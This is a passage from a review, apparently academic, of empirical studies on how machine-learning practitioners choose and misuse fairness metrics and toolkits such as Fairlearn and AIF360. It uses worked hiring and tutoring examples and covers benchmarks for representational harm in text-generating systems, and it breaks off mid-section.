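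The participants were 11 practitioners who had encountered fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. They had an average of three years of machine-learning experience. Each worked alone for 30 to 60 minutes, exploring about 650 records of students at Portuguese secondary schools and training a model to help teachers decide who needed tutoring. In an hour-long interview, they then spent about 30 minutes looking at Fairlearn and AIF360, chose one, and tried to assess and improve the fairness of their model.

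Deng and colleagues also ran an anonymous online survey of practitioners. Of the 71 people who started it, 56 completed at least one section and only 21 finished, so the number of answers varies by question.

For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners between April and June 2022. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360 and ten had no practical experience with fairness metrics. All 30 worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten novices then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and worked on a similar problem, predicting who would make heavy use of medical services. The researchers could therefore compare the novices before and after the tutorial, and compare novices with experienced users on the first task.

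The researchers had planted problems in the data. In the hospital records, for example, they made a patient's region correlate closely with race, so a model without access to race could still infer it. According to the supplement by Balayn and colleagues, participants could write code or just describe what they would do, and the interviewers supplied ready-made code for many of the steps participants described. The study is therefore better evidence of what practitioners intend to do than of what they would manage to implement themselves.

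Both samples consist of volunteers. Deng and colleagues began recruiting through their own contacts and heard from 41 people, of whom 11 completed the study. Balayn and colleagues recruited partly through the toolkits' own chat channels and did not pay participants. People who give up an hour or two to discuss fairness probably care about it more than most developers do, so the mistakes they made may well be more common among other developers.

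### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Nine of the 11 participants in the tutoring study assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. One said that "the first thing is, of course, check the sex". Deng and colleagues report that seven of the nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features such as sex or address. (The participant codes printed for the two groups don't quite match, so the counts may be off by one.) None of the seven considered whether another, apparently neutral feature might carry the same information, which is why fairness through unawareness fails.

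This mistake has little to do with the definition of any metric, since a developer could know exactly what demographic parity requires and still believe that deleting sex from the data will achieve it. Time pressure is also an unlikely cause, because participants explored the data and framed the problem in their own time before the interview.

One of the seven said, "To make the model fair, I'd rather just remove it before training". This may express a false belief that removing sex from the data evens out the results, or it may express the view that a fair model is one that takes no account of sex, in which case removing it makes the model fair by definition. An interviewer could have distinguished the two by showing participants that boys and girls still received tutoring at different rates after the deletion, and asking whether they still considered the model fair.

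The interviews by Balayn and colleagues suggest that some practitioners need only a hint to grasp an idea they had missed. One participant hadn't thought of proxies during the task but, after an interviewer mentioned them, realised that "just protecting some variables doesn't mean that you have removed completely that bias".

### Changing the problem to suit the toolkit

Seven participants in the tutoring study had framed the task as regression, in which the model predicts a number, such as a student's grade. Then they discovered that both toolkits offer better support for classification, where the model predicts a category such as "needs tutoring" or "doesn't". Five of the seven switched to classification. One replaced a linear regression with a decision tree because Fairlearn's example notebook used one, and following the example was "easier this way". Another said they would have chosen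 classification from the start if they had known what the toolkits supported.

Switching from regression to classification can change what a fairness metric detects. Suppose grades run from 0 to 20 and students below 10 need tutoring. A model predicts boys' grades correctly but overestimates every girl's grade by two points. In the regression version, comparing average errors reveals the two-point difference between girls and boys. In the classification version, the model misclassifies only the girls whose true grade is 8 or 9, who miss out on tutoring because their predicted grade is 10 or 11. If few girls have those grades, the true positive rates for boys and girls will be almost equal and the model will look nearly fair. If the school raised the cut-off to 12 and many girls had grades of 10 or 11, the same model would show a large gap.

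Classification is still a reasonable way to frame this task, because teachers have to decide who gets a tutor and classification metrics apply directly to that decision. But the reason for the change should worry the school, since it was convenience and had nothing to do with the students. Two participants said openly that they preferred what the toolkit supported, and nothing they said suggests that they had misunderstood a metric.

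Participants didn't need the switch to compare the groups, because Fairlearn's table of results by group can show average error as easily as selection rate. Some might have found this out if they'd had more than half an hour to explore. The difficulty also arises outside the study. One survey respondent reported that AIF360 was hard to apply to many of their team's models because these weren't yes-or-no classifiers.

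Only two participants objected to reframing the problem. One argued that the type of problem "should not be dependent on the functionality of the toolkits". This participant recognized that mistake but had made another by wanting to delete sex from the data.

### Copied examples and unexamined metrics

When the 11 participants began to write code, most pasted it from the toolkits' tutorials or documentation. Deng and colleagues saw only one participant try to reason about what a particular metric or sensitive feature would imply. That participant, a data scientist who worked at a retailer and had a background in sociology, was also one of the seven who had tried to remove or ignore sensitive features.

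In the tutoring task, a positive prediction means that a student needs help. Equal opportunity would require the model to identify the same share of struggling girls as of struggling boys. Demographic parity would require it to offer tutoring to the same share of all girls as of all boys, even if far more boys were failing. A teacher could argue for either metric. A developer who copies an example ends up with the metric its author picked for a different problem, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

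The study's time limit must account for some of this. AIF360 offered more than 71 metrics for detecting bias at the time, and participants had about 15 minutes with each toolkit. That is less than 13 seconds per metric, too little for anyone to compare them properly. But when Deng and colleagues asked about this, participants said they would look for a quick solution at work too. In the survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the final question agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

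People who copy a toolkit's example may still be interested in the definitions. Of 39 survey respondents, 32 gave learning about fairness concepts and terminology as a likely reason for exploring a toolkit. The participant who had switched to a decision tree to follow Fairlearn's example also said that explanations of the metrics mattered more to them than code for reducing bias. Others complained that the documentation used unintuitive names and didn't explain why anyone would want a given metric. These complaints are evidence that some participants didn't know the definitions, though nobody tested their knowledge.

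Balayn and colleagues found that people with much longer exposure to the toolkits sometimes chose metrics just as uncritically. They classed participants as taking a toolkit "at face value" if they ran all its metrics without considering what they meant, or declared a model satisfactory once some metric, often an arbitrary one, reached a certain value.

| Experience with algorithmic fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
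|---|---|
| None before the tutorial | 6 of 10 |
| Some (apparently a year or less) | 4 of 9 |
| Much (apparently two years or more) | 2 of 11 |

The years of experience in the table are inferred from the group sizes, which match the supplement's breakdown of participants by experience. The trend is plausible, but the groups are small. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 6 of 10 and 2 of 11 would still occur about 8% of the time.

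Developers can have good reasons for running every metric. The supplement by Balayn and colleagues lists 11 participants who would compute all the available metrics, and four of them also gave reasons for preferring some over others, such as the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. One of the four wanted to check all of Fairlearn's group metrics because the model would be used on hospital patients, for whom fairness matters. In the hiring example, a developer who computed both of Fairlearn's summary numbers would have seen the damage the lottery did.

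Fairness metrics can't all agree when base rates differ and the model is imperfect. A developer then has to decide which gap between groups matters, and can't do so without knowing what each metric measures. A developer who computes 70 metrics can also nearly always find a few that look good. One participant, who relied on intuition, said they would compute statistical parity "for sure" and then "probably go down the list".

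Of the 30 participants, 15 gave at least one substantive reason for choosing a metric, and many gave more than one. Nine weighed the consequences of different errors, nine would turn to outside sources such as doctors or the law, and eight considered whether the task called for equal accuracy or an equal share of some resource. One participant chose thoughtfully despite lacking knowledge, admitting to having no real idea of the best metric for the hospital task but saying that a doctor would know.

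What the six novices lacked is less clear. They had just heard an explanation of how different fairness definitions are computed, and the interviewers asked them to confirm that the tutorial had achieved its aim. Their answers showed how confident they felt but did not test their understanding. A novice who ran every metric might not have understood the definitions, or might have understood them but not thought to choose among them.

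Participants seem to have had some understanding of the metrics but not to have examined their choice. The best evidence is that they did reflect on it once the interviewers asked about specific cases and what each option would mean in them, which someone who had understood nothing would have struggled to do. However, the interviewers' questions may have supplied some of the missing explanation.

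Some novices thought of "bias" only as a statistical skew, such as the error of a particular blood pressure monitor, and did not connect it with unfair treatment of a group. Three participants with long experience of machine learning but none of fairness had never heard of equalised odds, yet they evaluated the model separately for subgroups of patients, which achieves much of what the metric is for.

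The label "at face value" also depends on the researchers' judgement. One participant said that if a toolkit implemented the techniques correctly, "I have faith in it", but elsewhere in the interview rejected the idea that a good metric means a good model and called for "a critical point of view". One researcher did much of the transcript coding, in discussion with colleagues, and other researchers might have applied the label differently.

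Noritsyna (2022) helped carry out the interviews and analysed what appear to be the same recordings for a bachelor's thesis, *Surfacing Differences in Practices When Building Fair Machine Learning Systems*. Many of the participants who had used a toolkit favoured the impact ratio, partly for the convenience of being able to compute it both before and after training. Before training, it compares how often each group has the favourable outcome in the data, and after training, how often the model predicts that outcome for each group. Equalised odds compares predictions with true outcomes, so developers can't compute it until they have a model. The impact ratio is therefore convenient for tracking a project from start to finish, but that doesn't determine whether a hospital should want equal selection rates.

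### Learning from code and learning from people

Years of experience explain only part of the difference between participants. Balayn and colleagues also asked where people had learned about fairness metrics. Seven had had more contact with the research community, through workshops or conferences for example, and three had worked with interdisciplinary teams. All ten judged metrics by how they suited the case at hand. Among those who had learned mainly from code, half looked at all the metrics without reflecting on their meaning, as did 70% of the novices. (This is a separate count from the six novices who took the toolkit at face value.)

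One participant's company had invited a Fairlearn developer to run workshops, and the participant came away with the message that code doesn't help people who don't understand what they are doing. Conversation probably teaches that understanding better than documentation does, because a colleague can ask why a false negative matters more than a false positive in a particular hospital, while an example notebook contains someone else's answer for another dataset.

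But nobody assigned the participants to these ways of learning. People who seek out researchers may already be more reflective, and according to the supplement, 10 of the 20 experienced participants had done research on fairness. They would also have known better what an academic interviewer hoped to hear. The result can't replace an experiment in which developers learn the same metrics either from code or in discussion, but it is a good reason to run one.

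There is even less evidence about courses. One participant whose training had used practical cases identified several possible harms in the data. Four others mentioned ethics courses that had introduced them to toolkits, but they raised no harms during the interview.

Noritsyna likewise found that participants' practices depended more on training or work in fairness than on having used a toolkit. Toolkit users differed from the rest mainly in that they talked about fairness metrics. Some did so only when prompted, although they knew the researchers had recruited them for their experience with a toolkit. Several had worked directly for the toolkits' developers. Ordinary users would probably have done worse, so the figure of 2 in 11 for highly experienced participants may be too optimistic.

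Balayn and colleagues also found that the toolkits had some benefits. In the first task, the novices didn't readily think about the fairness of the model's outputs. After the tutorial, they discussed how the model might treat groups unequally and the trade-offs between metrics, though sometimes superficially. One said that seeing the toolkit work "made me realize that it's not only about the dataset". Another could imagine running a quick check and unexpectedly finding a problem that needed a closer look.

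It is uncertain how much of this new awareness was due to the software. The tutorial both explained the idea of fairness metrics and demonstrated the toolkit, and no comparison group received only the explanation. Participants in this group said that their discussion with the interviewers had helped them more than the toolkit had. The interviews also took place in one sitting, so they can't show whether the awareness lasted.

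Among more experienced practitioners, 55% said that toolkits could mislead people or narrow their thinking about fairness. One expected developers to misuse the statistical parity difference as it became better known, just as they had used precision and recall without knowing what the terms meant. These practitioners were giving opinions about other people's understanding, but they had seen the toolkits in use.

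Balayn and colleagues noticed no differences between Fairlearn users and AIF360 users in how they thought about harms, but the groups were so small that they could easily have missed a modest difference. In *Harmful Impacts of ML*, Balayn and Gadiraju (2025) report from 30 interviews that developers follow no common standard for dealing with harms. The earlier paper has the same lead author and number of interviews. If the interviews are the same, the later paper adds analysis but no independent evidence.

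### Toolkits in public code

In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) looked on the code-sharing site GitHub for evidence of what developers do in their own projects, which interviews about a set task don't show. They found 204 projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries, including Fairlearn and AIF360. In 144 of these (71%), developers were learning about the libraries or trying them out. The researchers classed the other 60 as attempts to solve real problems, such as deciding who gets credit.

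Of these 60 projects, 50 used basic measures such as the number of false positives, and ten directly used group fairness metrics such as demographic parity. None used metrics for individual fairness. Basic measures can also be used to check fairness. A developer who counts false positives separately for men and women needs only the number of actual negatives in each group to compare false positive rates, which is one of the two comparisons equalised odds requires. The 50 projects could therefore include both careful custom comparisons and models that nobody checked for differences between groups.

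Some of the 60 projects may not be real applications either. One, which predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, has a comment in its code that reads "Is there significant bias in your model for either race or gender?" The phrase "your model" suggests a course exercise or a template. If so, the choice of metrics reflects the judgment of whoever wrote the exercise more than that of the developer who completed it.

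Another project, on the use of force by police, shows how a mistake can sit unnoticed in code that runs. In an excerpt that Das and colleagues print, the developer calls AIF360's function for the impact ratio, subtracts 0.5 and stores the size of the difference. An impact ratio of 1 means that both groups receive the favourable outcome at the same rate, so the distance from equality is the distance from 1:

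| Impact ratio | Distance from 1 | Number the code stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (equal rates) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 (half the other group's rate) | 0.5 | 0 |

Anyone who read the stored number as a measure of unfairness would rank these three cases backwards and rate the most unequal one as perfect. The developer may have misunderstood the ratio or taken the line from somewhere else. The excerpt doesn't show which, or how the developer used the number afterwards.

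Some users ask for help choosing a metric in public discussions. Das and colleagues collected 4,212 posts and comments from the places where users and maintainers of 11 of the libraries report problems. About a fifth were requests for opinions, such as which fairness metric to use in a certain situation, although this category also includes questions about how to develop the libraries. In one thread on Fairlearn's page, a user asks how to tell two metrics apart. The users who asked about metrics had noticed that they had a choice to make, unlike most of the participants who pasted code in the tutoring study.

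All this evidence comes from code that people chose to publish. A bank's credit model is unlikely to be on GitHub, and a company's developers may ask colleagues for advice instead of a public forum.

### AI assistants

The toolkits have changed since 2022. Several participants in the tutoring study liked a Fairlearn dashboard that let them scan for disparities, but its developers had stopped work on it by the time Deng and colleagues published. More importantly, a developer can now ask an AI coding assistant for a fairness check and get finished code without opening a toolkit's documentation. If the request doesn't name a metric, the assistant has to supply one. Developers who copy from a tutorial at least see a list of alternatives, and may see an explanation of when the example applies.

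A brief search found new tools but no study of developers using an assistant to choose or compute a metric, though such studies may exist. *Bita* (2025) presents an assistant for software testers that combines a language model with a search for relevant documents. Its developers tried it on sample tasks, such as identifying possible biases in a system and reviewing a test plan, and compared it with existing fairness-testing tools. Such trials can show whether the assistant's suggestions are sensible, but it would take a study with users to show whether testers would notice a bad one.

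*FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a tool that runs fairness checks inside the developer's code editor. It argues that toolkits such as AIF360 and Fairlearn require a lot of work before they reveal any problem, which fits the behaviour of the participants who went straight for a quick-start guide. However, the tool offers fewer statistical metrics than those toolkits, so its designers have made more of the choice for the user. Developers who use it might check for unfairness more often but think less about what the checks measure.

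Assistants can also introduce unfairness into the model itself. *FairCoder* (2025) tests for social bias in the code that language models write for high-stakes decisions. Its prompts mention sensitive attributes and request functions and tests for those functions. This problem is separate from the choice of metric, but both could arise in one project if a developer asked the same assistant to write a function that scores job applicants and then to check whether the scores were fair.

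The think-aloud design would suit this situation well. Researchers could give developers the tutoring data and an assistant, then record whether the developers name a metric in their request, ask why the assistant chose its metric, and can explain the result to a teacher. Half the participants could use a toolkit's documentation instead. If both groups had a full day, the researchers could also see how much of the copying in 2022 was due to the half-hour limit.

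## What development teams count as a fairness measurement

Fairness toolkits list fairness metrics, but in an ordinary project the team has to decide for itself what would count as evidence that a model is fair. When describing how they measure fairness, many practitioners name the figures they already use to check the model's accuracy, and some say they measure nothing.

### What 26 practitioners said they measured

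Boufaied and colleagues asked 26 interviewees which metrics their teams had used to validate fairness requirements, the conditions a system must meet to count as fair. The interviewees had between six months and 18 years of experience, and most worked in teams of four to 12 people. The recruitment messages didn't mention fairness, so this sample should include fewer people already interested in fairness than the samples in the toolkit studies.

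The researchers grouped the answers into three themes. Their paper contains two sets of counts, one in the main results and one beside a list of the metrics people named, and doesn't explain why they differ.

| What the team used | Examples | Main results | List of metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit fairness metrics | Statistical parity, equalised odds, calibration by group | 3 | 2 |
| Ordinary performance metrics | Accuracy, F1 score, confusion matrix | 11 | 16 |
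| Little or nothing | No metrics, informal checks | 12 | 8 |

On either count, no more than three of the 26 used a metric designed to measure fairness. The other two themes overlap, since one participant's answer, "No metrics... only accuracy", would fit either.

At least two people outside the first theme compared groups. One, a computer science professor working on health care, described measuring the gap in false positives between groups, but also named the F1 score as a main fairness metric. Another tested a chatbot by giving it the same query with test cases for Christians and for Muslims and checking that the results were equal. The researchers classified the chatbot check as limited or absent evaluation, although it is closer to a fairness test than an accuracy figure is.

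A data science manager, who used Fairlearn to visualise the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, gave the fullest list of explicit metrics. The list included both statistical parity and demographic parity, which are two names for the same metric. The manager may have been speaking loosely, but naming metrics in an interview doesn't prove that someone knows what they measure. Boufaied and colleagues are also inconsistent, since they introduce the two names as one definition and later write that a model is unlikely to satisfy both.

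### What they meant by fairness

When asked what fairness meant in AI development, 12 of the 26 interviewees talked about the quality or balance of the data, 10 about the model's behaviour towards different groups, and 4 about ethical conduct. An answer could count towards more than one theme. One of the four who talked about ethical conduct called fairness "more of an ethical term" and had no way to quantify it.

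Developers who think of fairness as balanced data have little reason to compute a metric on the finished model, because they check for fairness before training. Seven participants reported balancing or resampling their data to promote fairness, and 11 had no technique for promoting it. But balanced data doesn't guarantee that a model will select from each group at the same rate. The company in the hiring example had 100 applicants from each group, but its model selected 56% of one and 38% of the other.

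It is also unclear what some participants wanted to balance. In machine learning, a "class" is usually one of the outcomes that a model predicts, such as "ill" or "healthy". One participant's early fairness concern was that "patients are more than healthy subjects" in the data, which is an imbalance between outcomes, not between groups of people. Developers commonly use the F1 score for this problem. If 95 of 100 people are healthy, a model that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate but identifies no patients, so its F1 score for identifying patients is zero. A developer who thinks of F1 as the measure that treats the smaller class fairly might offer it as a fairness metric. This would explain an otherwise odd choice, but it is a guess about their reasoning.

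Other participants used "fair" for a model that works equally well under all conditions. One wanted consistent traffic predictions across all types of road, and another wanted the same performance in every region, regardless of the weather. These systems don't obviously make decisions about people, so there may be no sensitive attribute by which to compare groups, and some of the teams that used no fairness metric may not have needed one.

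Some participants also misunderstood fairness. One researcher, using a covid-19 dataset as an example, said that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". After the interviewers explained fairness as the absence of discrimination and gave an example of favouritism towards wealthy people, the researcher gave fuller and more relevant answers. Another participant had never heard the term but eventually described a model in which sensitive attributes don't affect the decision. Both seem to have lacked the vocabulary more than the ability to understand the idea, though they may partly have been repeating what they had just heard.

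### Whether seniority mattered

Boufaied and colleagues report no meaningful differences by role, seniority or region. They checked whether the people who expressed each theme had different levels of experience. This can show that a theme isn't confined to beginners, but beginners and veterans might still express it at different rates.

The paper also inconsistently describes the participants who used explicit fairness metrics, calling them senior in its results section and early- to mid-career in its discussion. The two it identifies had nine and six years of experience, which makes them senior by its own definition, and only six of the 26 participants had worked that long. If experience made no difference, two participants picked at random would both come from that group of six about 5% of the time. Because this pattern was noticed after the fact in a handful of people, it is at most a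 hint that more experienced developers are more likely to use explicit metrics.

Long experience did not guarantee familiarity with fairness metrics. A data scientist with ten years in the field named the confusion matrix and the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off changes. An equally experienced researcher only looked at the data.

### What an accuracy figure can hide

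Suppose the company in the hiring example is choosing between three models. Each makes 40 mistakes on the 200 applicants, so each is 80% accurate overall. Group A still has 60 qualified applicants and group B has 30.

| Model | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | TPR, A | TPR, B | FPR, A | FPR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uneven | 90% | 70% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
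| Strict on B | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The uneven model makes 10 of its mistakes in group A and 30 in group B. It rejects 10% of the qualified people in A and 30% of those in B, so a qualified applicant from B is three times as likely to be wrongly denied an interview. The overall figure is still 80%.

A team that calculates accuracy separately for each group, as one interviewee described doing for gender and age, would notice the problem. But the model that is strict on B would also pass this check, because it makes 20 mistakes in each group and so is equally accurate for both. In A, it rejects 12 qualified people and selects eight unqualified ones. In B, it rejects 18 of the 30 qualified people and selects two unqualified ones. A qualified applicant from B is therefore half as likely to be selected as one from A.

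The reason is that accuracy adds two kinds of success together:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

Here p is again the base rate. A group can reach 80% accuracy with many combinations of TPR and FPR, so two groups with equal accuracy may not satisfy equalised odds, which requires both rates to match. Equalised odds does not guarantee equal accuracy either. The original model has both only because it correctly identifies qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. If its false positive rate fell to 0.10 in both groups, equalised odds would still hold, but accuracy would be 84% in A and 87% in B.

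The F1 score is no better as a substitute. It combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Across all applicants, the original model has an F1 score of 0.78 and the uneven one 0.79, so a team that chose by F1 would pick the uneven model. Comparing F1 between groups would make the original model look unfair, even though it satisfies equalised odds. It scores 0.83 in group A and 0.71 in group B because F1 depends on the share of each group that is qualified.

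Separate confusion matrices for each group contain everything needed to calculate the group metrics, but a single matrix for everyone doesn't. The short answers that Boufaied and colleagues print often don't show which kind a team had, so some of the people they counted as using a substitute may have needed only a simple division to get a real fairness metric.

Accuracy by group can also be the right measure when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, or when only one kind matters. An engineer in Ecuador told the interviewers that a model trained on US data kept failing to recognise people with dark skin. The problem in that case is the failure to recognise someone, so comparing failure rates between groups measures it directly.

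### A survey that found much wider use

In *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering* (2024), Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues report a survey from May and June 2023 in which fairness definitions seem far more common. Of 117 practitioners, 86 had used at least one of three families of definitions in their work. Statistical definitions, such as demographic parity, compare groups, similarity-based definitions compare individuals, and causal definitions concern how the sensitive attribute affects the outcome. At least 60% of respondents said they had experience with each of five fairness toolkits, including AIF360 and Fairlearn.

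The two samples were very different. The researchers recruited survey participants through Prolific, a paid research platform, and filtered for people who described themselves as excited and highly motivated at work. In a notice, they asked anyone without experience of machine learning and fairness not to take part, and they discarded the answers of 32 people who said they had never worked on a project where fairness was critical. The people interviewed in 2025 only needed to have worked on AI.

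The questions also differed. The survey described each family of definitions before asking about it, and recognising something from a description is easier than recalling which metric one's team computed. The families are also broad, so using a statistical definition could mean testing for equalised odds before every release or comparing the averages of two groups once. Since the closed questions covered families and not individual metrics, the survey can't show how many respondents had used a particular metric such as demographic parity.

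Respondents named individual metrics mainly in their open answers. They mentioned equalised odds and demographic parity, and one suggested chi-squared tests and t-tests, which assess whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would produce. Many of these answers describe possible methods rather than ones the respondent had used. The researchers had already removed ten submissions whose open answers seemed to be written by a chatbot.

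Some answers also suggest that respondents had misidentified the definitions they claimed to use. One respondent's example of a similarity-based definition was making the distribution of admitted students the same for all races, but that compares groups. Another mentioned cosine similarity, which measures how alike two documents are. It could be used in a definition of individual fairness, but it doesn't specify how a system should treat anyone. The paper presents both answers as examples of the definition in use.

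Respondents also rated each family of definitions for clarity, usefulness and feasibility. At least 65 of the 117 rated the statistical definitions high or very high on both clarity and usefulness. The clarity ratings measure how confident respondents were that they understood the definitions, not whether they did. Respondents were divided on feasibility, with as many rating the definitions highly feasible as slightly or moderately feasible.

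The difference between 86 of 117 in the survey and three of 26 in the interviews is therefore less of a contradiction than it appears. The interviews are better evidence of what an ordinary team does without prompting. The survey shows that many people who consider themselves experienced in fairness recognise the main ideas, though some may confuse them with one another.

### What researchers compute

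Academic papers use explicit fairness metrics much more often. Putman, Lewis and Rudoler's *How is fairness measured in practice?* reviewed 312 peer-reviewed papers from 2015 to March 2025 that applied a definition of bias or fairness to an algorithm's predictions on real-world data. About 90% concerned yes-or-no predictions. The papers used 144 mathematically distinct metrics, with a median of three per paper, and 28 papers proposed a new one.

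Sixty of the 144 metrics derive from the confusion matrix, and these account for 787 of the 989 uses, or 80%. Equalised odds is a typical example. The papers compare the matrix's four counts across groups, which differs from how the matrix is used in most of the interviews.

The reasons that the papers gave for choosing their metrics are less impressive:

| Justification for the metrics | Papers | Share |
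|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers had used them | 235 | 75.3% |
| A plausible argument without evidence | 32 | 10.3% |
| Evidence that they suited the case | 15 | 4.8% |
| Replication of an earlier study | 11 | 3.5% |

Citing an earlier paper resembles copying an example from a toolkit's documentation, as participants did in the tutoring study. Researchers presumably have more than 15 minutes to choose a metric, so lack of time can't fully explain why developers borrow theirs. Researchers who cite a paper may have thought carefully about the choice without writing down their reasoning. But Putman and colleagues found that only two of the 312 papers had involved people who use the algorithm, and none had involved people about whom it makes predictions, which means few researchers had asked anyone affected whether the metric captured what mattered to them.

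In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) counted the metrics in 95 studies from software engineering, the part of the literature closest to developers' work.

| Metric, including close variants | Studies out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Average odds difference | 26 |
| Statistical parity difference | 25 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 24 |
| Disparate impact (the impact ratio) | 13 |
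| Counterfactual fairness | 2 |

Individual fairness came up in 36 of the 95 studies, and some of these also used the group metrics in the table. Researchers measured individual fairness in so many ways that no single metric was clearly the most common.

The average odds difference is the mean of two gaps between groups, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. AIF360's metric of this name keeps the plus or minus signs of the gaps, so they can cancel out. In the uneven hiring model, group B's true positive rate is 0.20 lower than A's and its false positive rate is 0.20 higher, so the average is zero and the model counts as perfectly fair. Fairlearn's equalised odds difference, which takes the larger gap, is 0.20 for the same model. Some variants of the average odds difference avoid the problem by averaging the absolute values of the gaps. A developer who adopts the metric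 because it is popular in the literature needs to know which version the code uses.

These counts are weak evidence of what companies do. In 82 of the 95 studies, all the authors worked at universities or research centres. The most popular datasets, on income in the US census and on German loan applicants, include yes-or-no labels and personal characteristics, and many companies lack such data about their own users. Nepomuceno and Petrillo judged that most of the proposed solutions were far from ready for industry.

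### Systems that generate text

The group metrics described so far all require a decision that is favourable or unfavourable to someone. A chatbot that writes a story or recommends soccer players makes no such decision, and often there is no single correct answer to compare its reply with. It can still cause what researchers call representational harm by portraying some social groups less favourably than others, demeaning them, or ignoring their existence. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) gives the examples of a system that calls a woman a nurse and a man a doctor in otherwise identical contexts, and one that lists only men when a user asks for talented soccer players.

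A team can get a yes-or-no result from text by having a person or another model judge whether each reply is demeaning. It can then compare the share of demeaning replies for different groups, much as demographic parity compares selection rates. But the comparison depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 replies about each of two groups, and four in each set are demeaning. An automatic filter catches all eight, but it also flags ten harmless replies about one group because they contain a slur that members of the group have reclaimed. The team would see rates of 14% and 4% and conclude that the chatbot treats the groups differently, although the filter's errors caused the entire difference.

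*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 12 practitioners about how they deal with such problems. The interviews took place between June and August 2024, and the *Gaps* paper is an earlier report on them. All the practitioners evaluated either systems built on large language models, such as search engines and chatbots, or content moderation tools for those systems. Seven had research roles, and half worked at large technology companies.

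Researchers have published many datasets and benchmarks for measuring fairness. StereoSet, for instance, pairs prompts that could elicit stereotypes with metrics for how often a model produces them. The interviewees knew of several such resources, but at most one or two of them used any given one. Five had been unable to use any published resource because they doubted its usefulness.

Some participants doubted that benchmarks measured what they were supposed to. One examined a dataset for detecting gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of the samples contained gender keywords but weren't about bias. Another said that every public benchmark their team used had a few rows that made no sense, which led the team to question the rest. Several complained that benchmarks never defined the concept they were meant to measure. If one benchmark counts only insulting stereotypes and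 another also counts flattering ones, the same chatbot can do well on the first and badly on the second without either result being wrong.

Half of the participants were also uncomfortable with public benchmarks because the questions might have been in a model's training data. Developers of language models seldom disclose that data, so a team that buys access to someone else's model can't check whether it includes the questions, and a good score could reflect memorised answers. The hiring metrics can have a similar problem if a company tests a model on the same applicants it was trained on, but the company can avoid this by setting aside new applicants for testing.

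Even a sound benchmark may not fit the product. A list of racial stereotypes is of limited use if few of them could plausibly come up in a customer service chat. All 12 participants had turned down published resources because they weren't specific enough, so ten had built their own tests from company data. One had written workplace scenarios because the available tests covered only ordinary chat. Others found a suitable public benchmark but used it only as inspiration for a private one, which avoids the risk that the model has memorised the public version. But outsiders can't examine a private test or compare its results with those for another system.

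Some teams preferred something closer to ordinary software testing, in which a program must pass a fixed set of cases before release. One participant wanted to know "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". Such a set is good for catching faults that return after an update, but much less useful for estimating how often the system causes harm. Even if the 30 cases were randomly sampled from real use rather than hand-picked, a system that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of passing all of them.

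Unlike the developers who pasted the first metric they found, these practitioners had looked at the published measures and rejected them for stated reasons, so not using a fairness benchmark can be a considered decision. They were less careful about reliability, which is whether a test gives similar results when repeated. None reported rejecting a published resource for being unreliable, although earlier research had found that small changes in wording or procedure can alter the results. Harvey and colleagues suggest that practitioners had usually rejected the resources for other reasons before reliability came up.

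The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know and interviewed only one. Many people declined because of confidentiality agreements, and those who took part probably had more trouble with published benchmarks than most. Everyone in the sample also evaluated such systems for work, so the study leaves out teams that release a chatbot without measuring representational harm.

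The chatbot tester whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed used a simpler method, changing only the religion in a query and comparing the replies. This resembles counterfactual fairness. However, a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a difference between the replies for Christians and Muslims means little unless it is larger than the usual difference between two replies for the same religion. The tester's team also rephrased its queries many times and picked the versions in which sensitive attributes affected the chatbot least. Building those versions into the product would be a sensible repair, but using them as evidence of fairness would mean reporting only queries that the team chose for their good results.

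## How company constraints shape the choice of metric

Some developers who copy the first metric from a tutorial might choose differently after learning about the alternatives, but others know the alternatives and still use a metric they consider second best. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 experts, 11 from industry and 10 from universities, about how companies evaluate fairness.

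The interviews were about recommender systems, which choose the songs, posts or products that each consumer sees. These systems can be unfair to consumers or to the providers, such as musicians and sellers, who depend on them for an audience.

Smith and colleagues describe three constraints on the experts who evaluate fairness in a company. Other teams have competing interests, the experts lack power or access to what they need, and they have to win management's support. They respond by satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing a good enough option instead of seeking the best one. Smith and colleagues use the term "pragmatic fairness" for the way these constraints lead to satisficing.

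The researchers relied on interviewees' reports and did not observe the decisions themselves. Someone who used a weak metric has a reason to blame management, and an observer might have found that nobody had proposed a stronger one. The researchers also didn't test anyone's knowledge of the metrics, and they accepted people who knew recommender systems but had no background in fairness. Some of the bluntest remarks about industry came from academics, including a university computer scientist who said that practitioners want the simplest ideas and the most profit for the least effort.

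### Measuring without group labels

Two of the industry experts had lacked the group labels that group metrics need, and used measures of inequality across the whole platform instead. One of them named the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2 × n² × mean of x)

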